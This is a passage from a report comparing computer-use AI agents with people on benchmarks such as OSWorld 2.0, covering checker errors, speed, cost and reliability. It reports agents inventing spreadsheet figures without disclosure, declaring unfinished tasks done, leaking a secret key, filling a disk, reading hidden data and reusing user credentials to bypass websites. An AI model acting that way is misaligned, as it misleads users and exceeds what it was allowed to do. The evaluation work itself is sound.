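- wrong verdicts: 14 × 0.175 ≈ 2.5 points
- corrected score: 86 + 2.5 = 88.5%

This counts broken tasks as successes, which is a bit generous. Removing them from the test instead gives 88.4%, so the choice makes little difference. The small sample has a larger effect, since the interval of 10–29% for OSWorld gives corrected scores from about 87% to 90%.

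The calculation is only an illustration because the error share comes from other agents' runs and probably changes as agents improve. A better agent fails fewer of the working tasks but still fails the broken ones. Suppose wrong verdicts always lowered an agent's score by 5 points. They would account for an eighth of the failures of an agent that scores 60%, but more than a third for one that scores 86%. Epoch AI's estimate that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors suggests that wrong verdicts could account for a large share of the best agents' failures.

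A fair correction would also apply to the students. If the checkers were also wrong about 17.5% of the students' failures, their score would rise from 72.4% to 77.2%, and Fable 5's lead would shrink from 13.6 points to about 11. The students gain more because they have more failures to overturn. Their results also predate the repair of OSWorld's checkers, so their share of wrong verdicts could well be higher.

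### Passes that were not passes

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they also can't say how often a checker passed bad work. This is a serious gap at 86% success, because there are six times as many passes as failures. If 3% of the passes were false, they would cancel the whole correction.

AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with human labels, provides some evidence on false passes. According to figures that Xue and colleagues reproduce, people agreed with only 79% of the passes that WebArena's scripts had given. The scripts still understated the agents' success, recording an average rate of 26% across four agents, while people judged it to be 38%. These figures imply that about a quarter of the recorded failures were wrong, close to the 21.7% in the audit, which drew its WebArena runs from the same collection. At these low scores, false failures outnumbered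 false passes by about three to one. If the same shares of recorded passes and failures were wrong for an agent with a high score, false passes would outnumber false failures, and the scripts would overstate its success.

False passes often happen because the checker looks for evidence that can appear even when the task wasn't done. When a WebArena task is to find a customer's name and email address, the answer only has to contain them, so an agent that gave these details for every customer in the shop would pass. *Surfer 2* counts 176 tasks with this kind of check and only 45 that require an exact match.

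The original WebArena does not reset its sites between tasks, so an agent's changes in one task carry over to the next, as Kerboua and colleagues point out. If a later task asks for the same change, the agent could pass by doing nothing. Leftover changes can also make an agent fail a task it should have passed. WebArena-Pro avoids both problems by resetting every application before each task.

A checker that looks only at the finished file will also pass an agent that ignored an instruction to use a particular program.

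Model judges can look at the whole run, which helps with these cases, but they also make mistakes. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge based on an open Qwen model disagreed with people on 21 of 150 runs. It passed 7 runs that people had judged failures and failed 14 that they had judged successes. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's overall success rate was still within 5 percentage points of the human one.

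### Tasks the agent has seen before

Even a real pass can overstate an agent's ability if the agent already knew the task, a problem researchers call contamination. Public benchmarks are vulnerable because their instructions, and often their answers, are online. These can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune an agent on the tasks, as AGI, Inc. did with OSWorld. Dong and colleagues add that an agent with web access may find the answers during the test.

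WebArena's templates make the problem worse, because an agent that has learned one task has an advantage on other tasks from the same template. The students whose results set OSWorld's human score did not have this advantage.

Hosted tests can block access to the outside web, but live tests can't because the agent has to search it. For live tests, Dong and colleagues recommend dating the tasks and recording which pages the agent visits. Another option is to keep replacing the tasks. These measures don't show how much contamination there is in current scores, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to find out.

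### Letting users choose the tasks: Computer Agent Arena

Contamination is much less of a problem if users make up the tasks. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where a user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop, perhaps with their own files, and types a request. Two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual machines. The user watches both recordings, says whether each agent did the task correctly, and votes for one of them or a tie.

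After filtering, Wang and colleagues had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. They turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *i* a strength *β<sub>i</sub>* and sets the probability that agent *i* beats agent *j* at

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *e*<sup>*β<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*β<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*β<sub>j</sub>*</sup>).

They then converted the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 and Operator fourth with 1064, so users would be expected to prefer Claude to Operator about 64% of the time.

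The agents are old, but the results show how much the choice of tasks matters. Users judged only 41.8% of the work correct for CoAct-1, a code-writing agent that once led OSWorld with about 60%. It did well on technical requests but often used code when clicking would have been better. Wang and colleagues also split 1,000 requests into those that resembled OSWorld's tasks and those that didn't, and the agents' ranking differed between the two groups. Some agents may therefore be better at OSWorld's kind of task than at computer use in general. The requests were short, about 17 words on average, and often vague.

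Correctness influenced the votes most. Speed and the number of steps made little difference when both agents had succeeded. Users also liked agents that asked one or two questions, and sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request and tried to fix its mistakes. A script that checks the final state doesn't measure these preferences.

But a vote only records which of two agents a user preferred, and both may have done unacceptable work. Users judged that even the top two agents got only about 52% of their tasks right. Users can also miss errors that don't show in the recording, which is one reason to have professionals grade specialised work. Most of the users were paid participants, all of whom had used AI tools before, so they may have asked for things they expected an agent to manage. All 12 contestants were agents, so the ratings can't show how any of them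 would have done against a person.

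## People and agents on the same tasks: steps, time and cost

Success rates don't measure how long an agent takes or what it costs. In 2025, an agent could spend 12 minutes on a formatting change that takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. By September 2026, the fastest accurate agents needed about 90 seconds per OSWorld task on average, while the students who set the human score took a median of 112 seconds. Agents are now probably faster than people who are new to a program, but still slower than people who know it well. They are also cheap to run, though an employer who has to check their work may not save much.

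### Where the time went in 2025

For *OSWorld-Human*, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, ran Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks and timed each part of its work. At every step, the agent called a large model to plan an action, and again afterwards to judge whether the action had worked. These calls took between 75% of the time (in VLC) and 94% (in GIMP). Clicks and keystrokes took 1% to 2%.

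The calls also got slower as a task went on, because each request contained the screenshots and plans from all the earlier steps. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, and an unnecessary step slowed the steps after it. In one task, the agent took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder.

To find out how many steps the tasks need, two computer science graduate students worked out a sequence of human actions for each of the 369 tasks and performed it to confirm that it passed the checker. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly ruled out scripts, which they thought a typical user couldn't write. They also counted the steps a second way, treating a series of actions as one step if a person could do them all without looking at the screen again, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks took an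 average of 13.6 single actions, or 5.9 steps when grouped this way.

The researchers then compared the sequences with published runs of 16 agents. Their main measure gives an agent less credit for a success the more steps it took:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *r<sub>t</sub>* × (human steps on task *t* / agent steps on task *t*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *r<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored 28.2% on this measure. Dividing the second number by the first gives 68%, so on the tasks it completed, the human sequence was on average about two thirds as long as the agent's. With grouped actions it was only 42% as long. The researchers put the leading agents at 1.4 to 2.7 times the necessary number of steps.

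This is a tough standard, because the sequences are close to the shortest possible and the two students could look up the solutions. The students in the original OSWorld study had never used the programs, so they must have taken many unnecessary steps too.

### Faster agents in 2026

Speeds from different papers are hard to compare because the computers and the waiting times between actions differ. For cua-speedrun, Aggarwal and colleagues ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. They timed each agent from when it received the instruction until it finished or reached its limit, so the times exclude setup and checking. To save money, they used 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to give roughly the same scores and ranking as a set of 295.

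The table shows five of the 56 tested combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. The scores include partial credit.

| Agent and reasoning effort | Mean score | Mean time per task | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
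| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |

Aggarwal and colleagues did not time any people, so they use the 112-second median from 2024, which comes from all 369 tasks. The agents' times in the table are means, which a few very slow tasks can raise a lot. Many tasks took the students 15 minutes or more, so the students' mean was probably well above 112 seconds, and the agents' real advantage may be larger than it looks. But the 50 tasks may be quicker than the full set. The fastest good agents probably at least keep up with newcomers, and they are further ahead on long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Pillai and colleagues give a median human time of about 1.6 hours, while the highest-scoring setup averaged 21 minutes and $8.18.

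Most of an agent's time still goes to the model. For GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the model and the agent program account for 76 of the 90 seconds, or 85%, about the same share as in 2025. But this agent needs only about six rounds per task because it sends around three actions at a time, the kind of grouping *OSWorld-Human* recommended. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra only one action per response at extra high effort, its score stayed the same but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

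Speeding up one step doesn't always make an agent faster overall. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort but only 268 at medium, because with less reasoning it kept repeating actions that didn't work. A faster connection to the desktop cut the time for carrying out GPT-6 Astra's actions from about 13 seconds per task to less than one, but the agent then received screenshots before menus and dialogs had opened. It had to wait and look again, and its total time rose from 90 to 99 seconds.

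### Small actions that people do in seconds

People are still much faster than agents at simple actions they have practised. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 small web tasks that each test one element of a page, such as a date picker or a slider. One person did every task twice, and the shorter recordings of each task average 4.8 seconds. The fastest agent setup took 3.7 times as long as the person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 seconds per success, compared with 7 for the person.

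The agents were also bad at some movements that people hardly think about. For example, they succeeded only 38% of the time at dragging the divider between two panes. They usually found the right control but couldn't move it to the right position. Guan and colleagues found no element that was hard for the person and easy for the agents.

Newer models would surely do better, but probably not enough to finish faster than the person. In cua-speedrun, GPT-6 Astra's model time is about 13 seconds per round, so a single round would usually take longer than the person took for the whole task. The comparison also favours the person, who had already done each task once, whereas OSWorld's students had to learn their way around an unfamiliar program. This probably explains why people win one comparison and lose the other.

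### Freelancers and agents on the same work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, made a similar comparison for longer tasks. They hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers could use any software, including AI, while a recording tool logged their mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots. Four agent setups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two models. To compare how people and agents worked, the researchers used a language model to group their actions into broader steps, such as cleaning data or making slides.

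On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the model fees for OpenHands were $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also took 96.4% fewer actions, but this is a weak measure of efficiency because an agent can type an entire file in one action.

The agents' work was worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% below the freelancers'. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other reports instead. The freelancers often did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones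 and tablets, while every agent's version worked only on laptops.

These agents are more than a year old, and current models read images much better, so the success rates are out of date. The agents' tendency to invent data is still a useful warning, because a made-up number in a spreadsheet looks just like a real one.

People and agents mostly followed the same broad steps but used different tools. The freelancers worked in applications like Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code for almost everything, even slides and logos, with a program-use rate of 93.8%.

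### Should a script count as using a computer?

Someone who only wants a finished spreadsheet may not care whether the agent clicked through menus or wrote a script. A script can even be better, since it can process 10,000 rows faster than a person and with fewer mistakes. An accountant who writes a macro is still using a computer. Few employers would require an agent to click through menus when it could write a script.

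The main argument for requiring agents to use the graphical interface is that scripts can't control some software. Most desktop programs have no general-purpose command line, according to *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026). Allowing scripts also complicates the comparison with people. If the students click and the agent writes scripts, the difference between their scores partly reflects who can program.

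*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods separately on 440 tasks in 18 programs. One group of agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and the other only a set of ready-made commands for each program. Neither group could edit the files directly with its own code.

GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks with the screen but only 24.3% with the commands. The newer GPT-5.5 passed 48.2% with the commands and took 188 seconds per task, compared with 456 for GPT-5.4 with the screen. Many of the failures were due to missing commands. After Zhou and colleagues used their knowledge of the checkers to add the missing commands, GPT-5.5 reached 69.3%. Its spreadsheet score didn't improve, however, and stayed below GPT-5.4's score with the screen. An agent that could write its own Python might have done better than both on spreadsheets.

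The October 2026 experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how much a score from code can depend on the software release. They tested four releases of each of six programs, keeping the tasks, agents and checkers the same. In every program, both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest. With three attempts per task, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 33% of the tasks in an old release of the mapping program QGIS and 65% in a recent one.

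One task was to colour a map by countries' GDP, using intervals of equal width. In the old release, the agent had to construct eleven intervals by hand and failed after 33 turns. The new release has a command that creates all the intervals from a single width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns. The experiment only tested agents that work through code, so it doesn't show whether agents that click are equally sensitive to changes in the software.

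If the question is whether an agent can take over someone's spreadsheet work, a task completed with a script should count. Such a result is weak evidence that agents use computers as well as people do, so benchmarks cited for that broader claim should report a separate score for agents that work only through the screen.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its agents see only screenshots and act through the mouse, keyboard and touch gestures, although they could presumably open a terminal on some machines. The 300 tasks cover six platforms and include 12 that combine a desktop with a phone. People with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks averaged 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task.

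| Platform | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Each of the six platforms has 48 tasks, so differences of about 10 points could easily be chance. The agents' lead on Linux and the people's leads on macOS and iOS are too large to explain that way. OSWorld runs on Linux, and developers have been able to practise on it since 2024, which may partly explain this pattern. The agents' lead over people on OSWorld probably doesn't extend to Macs and iPhones.

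### The cost of an accepted result

The $2.39 that an agent charges for an attempt is not what a client pays for usable work. Someone has to check the result, failed attempts cost money too, and some errors get past the check. A simple formula for the cost of one accepted result is

*C* = (*a* + *k*) / *p* + *e* × *L*,

where *a* is the cost of an attempt, *k* is the cost of checking it, *p* is the share of attempts that pass the check, *e* is the share of accepted results with an error that the check missed, and *L* is the average loss from such an error.

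The study of freelancers supplies two of the numbers needed for an example: $2.39 for an attempt by OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, and $24.79 for a freelancer. The others are assumptions. Suppose a check costs $5, about a fifth of the freelancer's fee, half of the attempts pass, and 5% of the accepted results contain a hidden error that costs $100 to put right. Then:

- attempts and checks: ($2.39 + $5) / 0.5 = $14.78
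- hidden errors: 0.05 × $100 = $5
- total: $19.78

The agent is about ten times cheaper per attempt but only 20% cheaper per accepted result. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $19.78 |
| 80% of attempts pass | $14.24 |
| Attempts are free | $15.00 |
| 10% of accepted results have a hidden error | $24.78 |
| A check costs $10 | $29.78 |
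| Freelancer | $24.79 |

In this example, a more expensive check or a few more hidden errors would eliminate the saving, and each result would cost $15 even if the agent were free. A careful client would also check the freelancer's work, making the freelancer somewhat more expensive than the table shows.

There is little good evidence on how long it takes people to check an AI's work. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who had AI do a whole task took 17.7% longer than those who worked without it, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Handing over the whole task would save no time if that were typical, but the percentages they report imply that only about three of the 48 freelancers worked this way, and they may have been less skilled to begin with.

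Hidden errors are clearly a problem for clients who rely on an agent's own report, although the error rate is uncertain. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed the checker. In 569 of them, the agent had checked its work in some way.

The formula also assumes that a client can rerun a failed task until it works. In cua-speedrun, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 87.2% of the tasks in one attempt and 88.0% in five, so retrying hardly helped. If a freelancer has to do the half that the agent fails, the total cost in the example is $22.29, only 10% less than hiring the freelancer for everything: $7.39 for the attempt and check, $12.40 for the freelancer's share and $2.50 for hidden errors in the agent's share.

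On very short tasks, even the agent's fee can matter. GPT-6 Astra costs $0.53 per OSWorld task, which is what a person on $17 an hour earns in the 112 seconds they would take to do it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the matching wage is about $3.50 an hour. But checking the agent's result for 30 seconds takes more than a quarter of the time the person would have needed to do the task.

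## OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take a person an hour or more

Most tasks on the original OSWorld take a person a few minutes. In June 2026 the same Hong Kong group released OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent at launch completed 20.6% of them, and the best current agents probably complete about a third. Developers report scores above 70%, but those include credit for unfinished tasks. Nobody seems to have published a human success rate, so it is unknown whether average people would do any better.

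### What the agents have to do

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They learned each field from YouTube tutorials, manuals and the software itself, then wrote each task's instruction, files and checker. Interviews with practitioners gave good ideas but were too expensive to do on a large scale. So although many tasks involve professional work, such as rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing, few come from people who do that work for a living.

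Sixty-two of the tasks need a browser. As with WebArena, the team built its own sites. There are 31, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Most have invented names (the Gmail copy is MailHub), which keeps agents from going to the real site by mistake.

In ten tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. In one, the agent fills in a purchase-order form according to rules a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent reads the requests, new messages make an exception for a camera, raise the limit on hardware spending from $1,000 to $2,000 and replace the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only at the start will get the form wrong.

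Six tasks require the agent to ask the user something. A language model plays the user, with only the facts that the task's author gave it. In a visa application, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. One agent filled in all nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate before submitting. It then noticed that the replacement had the same account number and deposit date as the original, and asked about that too.

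These two features make OSWorld 2.0 resemble working for someone more than most benchmarks do. But they appear in at most 16 of the 108 tasks, so they have little effect on the overall score.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the checker tests them against the final state, regardless of the order in which the agent worked. Scripts do most of the scoring, and a language model judges the remaining 11.5% of the total score, such as whether an email suits its context. Binary completion means that the agent met every checkpoint.

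### An expense claim in 493 steps

Yuan and colleagues give a detailed account of one run. The user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the costs reimbursed. The receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and the employer's rules are open in LibreOffice. The run went roughly like this:

1. The agent read the rules, which give an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference flights, for example) and list the documents to attach.
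2. From step 10 it went through the inbox for receipts. One Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99. Only the total belongs on the form.
3. At step 139 it opened an old expense claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
4. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions by "Travel" and compared two flights and two Airbnb stays with the receipts.
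5. At step 274 it wrote a Python script to put screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents.
6. From step 290 it filled in the claim, with five lines of expenses. It attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

The run earned a partial score of 0.76. The location for the daily allowance was slightly wrong, and a few images were missing from the attachments. The run counts as a failure under binary completion.

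Both numbers are fair, for different reasons. The agent did most of the tedious work, and someone who knew about the errors could fix them in minutes. But the agent had already submitted the claim, so the user might first hear about the errors from the finance office.

### The launch results

Every agent in the table had up to 500 steps per task. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

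| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 83.5% on the original OSWorld. Because OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 20.6% score runs from about 13% to 28%, so Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

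At launch, one attempt by the best agent, Opus 4.8, cost about $72, the same as paying a person $45 an hour for a task that takes 1.6 hours, and four out of five attempts failed. Costs had fallen a lot by August, when Simular was reporting $15.70 per task for its agent Sai, according to Steel.dev.

Models completed a smaller share of the longer tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, 17% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes, and none of the 17 longest, which take between 163 minutes and six hours. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 also completed none of the longest tasks. The breakdown doesn't include Opus 4.8. A score of zero could be due to chance, since an agent that completes 13% of tasks regardless of length would fail 17 in a row about 9% of the time. But all four models also did worse in the second-longest group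 than in the shortest, though Sonnet only slightly, so the decline is probably real.

Length can't be the main reason for the low scores, though. Even on tasks of less than 45 minutes, none of these four models completed more than a quarter. Some tasks are hard for agents because of things people barely notice. In a hotel booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person follows it with the mouse, but an agent finds the close button in a screenshot, and the advertisement has often moved by the time the agent clicks.

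### Why the agents failed

Agents could generally operate the programs, and failed more often because they lost track of a requirement or stopped too soon. On the purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones below it. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late.

To find out how common such problems were, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the runs of four models, including its own, and people then checked the labels. GPT-5.5 stopped too early in 83% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in 80%, meaning that they declared the task finished while work remained or without checking the result properly. GPT-5.5 ran out of steps or time in only one of its 108 runs, which explains why extra steps didn't help it. In Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a public table of results, GPT-5.5 completes 13% of the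 tasks whether the limit is 150 steps or 500.

The agents also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. An agent that made no mistakes would have nothing to repair, but most of these runs ended with something wrong in the final result, so more checking would very likely have helped.

Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. One of the same labels marks a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or checker recorded, and it applied to 43% of GPT-5.5's runs and 40% of Opus 4.7's. This label covers expired logins and missing files as well as scoring errors, and a run with a mismatch may have failed for other reasons too. But it also includes cases like the visa application, where Opus 4.7 noticed the missing money, got a corrected certificate and submitted the form, but lost points because of how the checker processed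 an answer.

Binary completion is very sensitive to errors of this kind. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects each checkpoint 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that flawless work passes all 27 checkpoints is then 0.99<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.76, so a perfect agent or person would score only 76%. The actual error rate is unknown. On a sample of 20 tasks, the model judge agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints it graded, but there is no such figure for the scripts that do most of the scoring.

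### Side effects

An agent can finish a task and do damage along the way. Yuan and colleagues added eight checks for harmful side effects on some tasks, but they report the results separately from the task scores, so an agent can do harm without losing points. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab together with a file that contained a secret key. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. A third repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

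OSWorld 2.0 also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for workarounds. In about 14% of the runs, the agent read hidden data, usually from the browser. In a third, it bypassed the normal interface. Opus 4.7 did this in 45 of its 108 runs, mostly by changing the computer's system environment, and GPT-5.5 in 27 of its 108.

Not all of this is harmful, and some of it resembles scripting a skilled user might choose. An employer would probably object more to the 12 runs in which an agent reused the user's login credentials to bypass a website's normal interface. People also leak keys and lose documents, but there is no count of how often they would do so on these tasks.

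Newer models seem to be more careful. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra failed 2.4% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI designed the test and made the model that did best, so the drop from its own earlier model is probably more informative than the comparison with Claude.

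### What a score of 73% means

Sai's partial score was 73.0%, but it fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev. In August 2026, a news report gave the 73% as a "success rate", and Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrongly took this to mean that agents could handle about three quarters of such tasks without human help.

Two agents can both have a partial score of 73% and finish very different numbers of tasks. Suppose each attempts ten tasks with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, 270 in all:

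| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with all 27 checkpoints met | 0 | 7 |
| Checkpoints met on the other tasks | 20 on each of seven tasks, 19 on each of three | 8 in total, across three tasks |
| Checkpoints met overall | 197 of 270 | 197 of 270 |
| Partial score | 73% | 73% |
| Binary completion | 0% | 70% |

Someone could leave Agent B to work alone if they had an easy way to spot its three bad results. With Agent A, they would have to check every task to find the seven or eight things that were wrong or missing.

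Sai is in between. Its completed tasks contribute 28.25 points to its partial score, so the other 44.75 points come from the 71.75% of tasks it didn't complete, where it earned 62% of the credit on average (44.75 / 71.75). That might save the user a lot of work or almost none, depending on which checkpoints it missed and how easy those misses are to find.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because partial scores separate them better, while Epoch AI charts binary completion. Binary completion is more useful for judging whether an agent can take over a task, even though a small mistake can make the whole task count as failed.

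### From 20.6% in June to 72.6% in September

By early September, OpenAI was reporting a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, about 18 points above June's best partial score of 54.8%. The 20.6% from June is on a different measure, so comparing it with OpenAI's figure would overstate the gain as 52 points. OpenAI identifies its figure as a partial score in its table of results but not in the main text of the announcement.

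Even those 18 points don't come from a like-for-like comparison. OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. This subset may be a little easier, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on it, compared with 62.6% in an earlier result OpenAI published. OpenAI also used the August release of the benchmark, which has different tasks and grading from the June one. Yuan and colleagues advise against comparing scores across releases.

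Reported scores for Claude Opus 5 span 7 points, which shows how much the set-up can matter. Its partial score was 68.3% in a run by Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark, and 70.6% in Anthropic's own run, according to Steel.dev. OpenAI lists 70.2% for the offline subset, from a run by the benchmark's makers. A later Anthropic table, which the website Tabbit reproduces, gives 75.4%, presumably because Anthropic had by then modified the tasks and the grading.

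Other teams give the agent different tools or use a different model as the judge. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can run shell commands as well as click. The same Qwen model runs the agent, simulates the user and grades the checkpoints that need a judge, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in the launch runs.

Few of these scores have been independently checked. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) notes that the official ranking did not change between June 25 and September 3. The next table therefore uses figures from developers and the benchmark's partners, as collected by Steel.dev.

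| Agent | Who ran it | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | 72.6% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's makers, June | 54.8% | 20.6% |

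Fable 5.1 has the highest binary score, 41.7%, but the modifications probably helped. In the table that Tabbit reproduces, Opus 5 completes 39.6% of the tasks, 8 points more than in Snorkel AI's run. If Fable 5.1 also gained 8 points, it would complete about 34% of the tasks under the official settings.

A similar guess puts GPT-6 Astra's binary completion at around 30%, less than half of the figure in the announcement. Sai has almost the same partial score as GPT-6 Astra and completes 28% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 completes 36%, with a partial score of 72.9% on Anthropic's modified version. Steel.dev has no results yet for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

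GPT-6 Astra is also faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. Using simulations of how long the models' responses take, OpenAI estimates about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for Sol. Both times are below the 1.6 hours that a person needs, but the person's time is for a finished task.

### How well would people do?

People completed every OSWorld 2.0 task, but only as part of building the test. Two annotators worked through each task to confirm that it was possible and that the checkpoints made sense, and the team revised or dropped tasks that had problems. These checks don't measure how often someone new to a task would succeed. The annotators were also reviewing the scoring rules, which the agents never saw.

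The human times are also rough. For each task, two annotators each gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and Yuan and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. Ranges of one to two hours and two to five hours, for example, would give √(90 × 210) ≈ 137 minutes. The team describes the result as an estimate for a skilled user, so the claim that the new tasks are 48 times longer than the original ones compares skilled users with the students, who were beginners. Beginners would need even more time on the new tasks.

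Many people would probably fail most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. On the original OSWorld, the students completed only about half of the tasks that took them longer than three minutes. OSWorld 2.0 includes work in programs most adults have never opened, for engineering drawings, circuit boards and medical scans. A person who did nearly everything right on the expense claim but forgot one attachment would fail, just as the agent did.

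An agent that completes a third of these tasks may therefore already do better than **an adult picked at random**. For **someone who uses a computer every day at work**, the answer probably depends on the task. Many office workers could file the expense claim correctly, but few could rebuild a machine part in FreeCAD. **A skilled user of the relevant program** would most likely beat current agents, since the annotators got through the tasks after learning much of the software from tutorials. Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are "far from professional-level computer use". This is plausible because the agents leave so much unfinished, though no group of professionals took the test.

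A human baseline would not be especially expensive. At 1.6 hours each, the 108 tasks would take one person about 173 hours. One run of Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark cost about $7,800, enough to pay that person $45 an hour. A useful baseline would need several people who had not seen the tasks or the scoring rules, ideally both ordinary office workers and people who know the software well.

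## Repeated runs and longer tasks: how reliable agents are

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again. On short desktop tasks, the best current agents seem very consistent. GPT-6 Astra apparently passed at least 84% of a set of OSWorld tasks in all five attempts. Researchers who tested slightly older models on other kinds of task found that they were much less consistent, and that consistency had improved only slightly over two years. Agents also become less reliable as tasks get longer. Some models with excellent scores cheat far more often than others.

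### One success in several tries, or success every time

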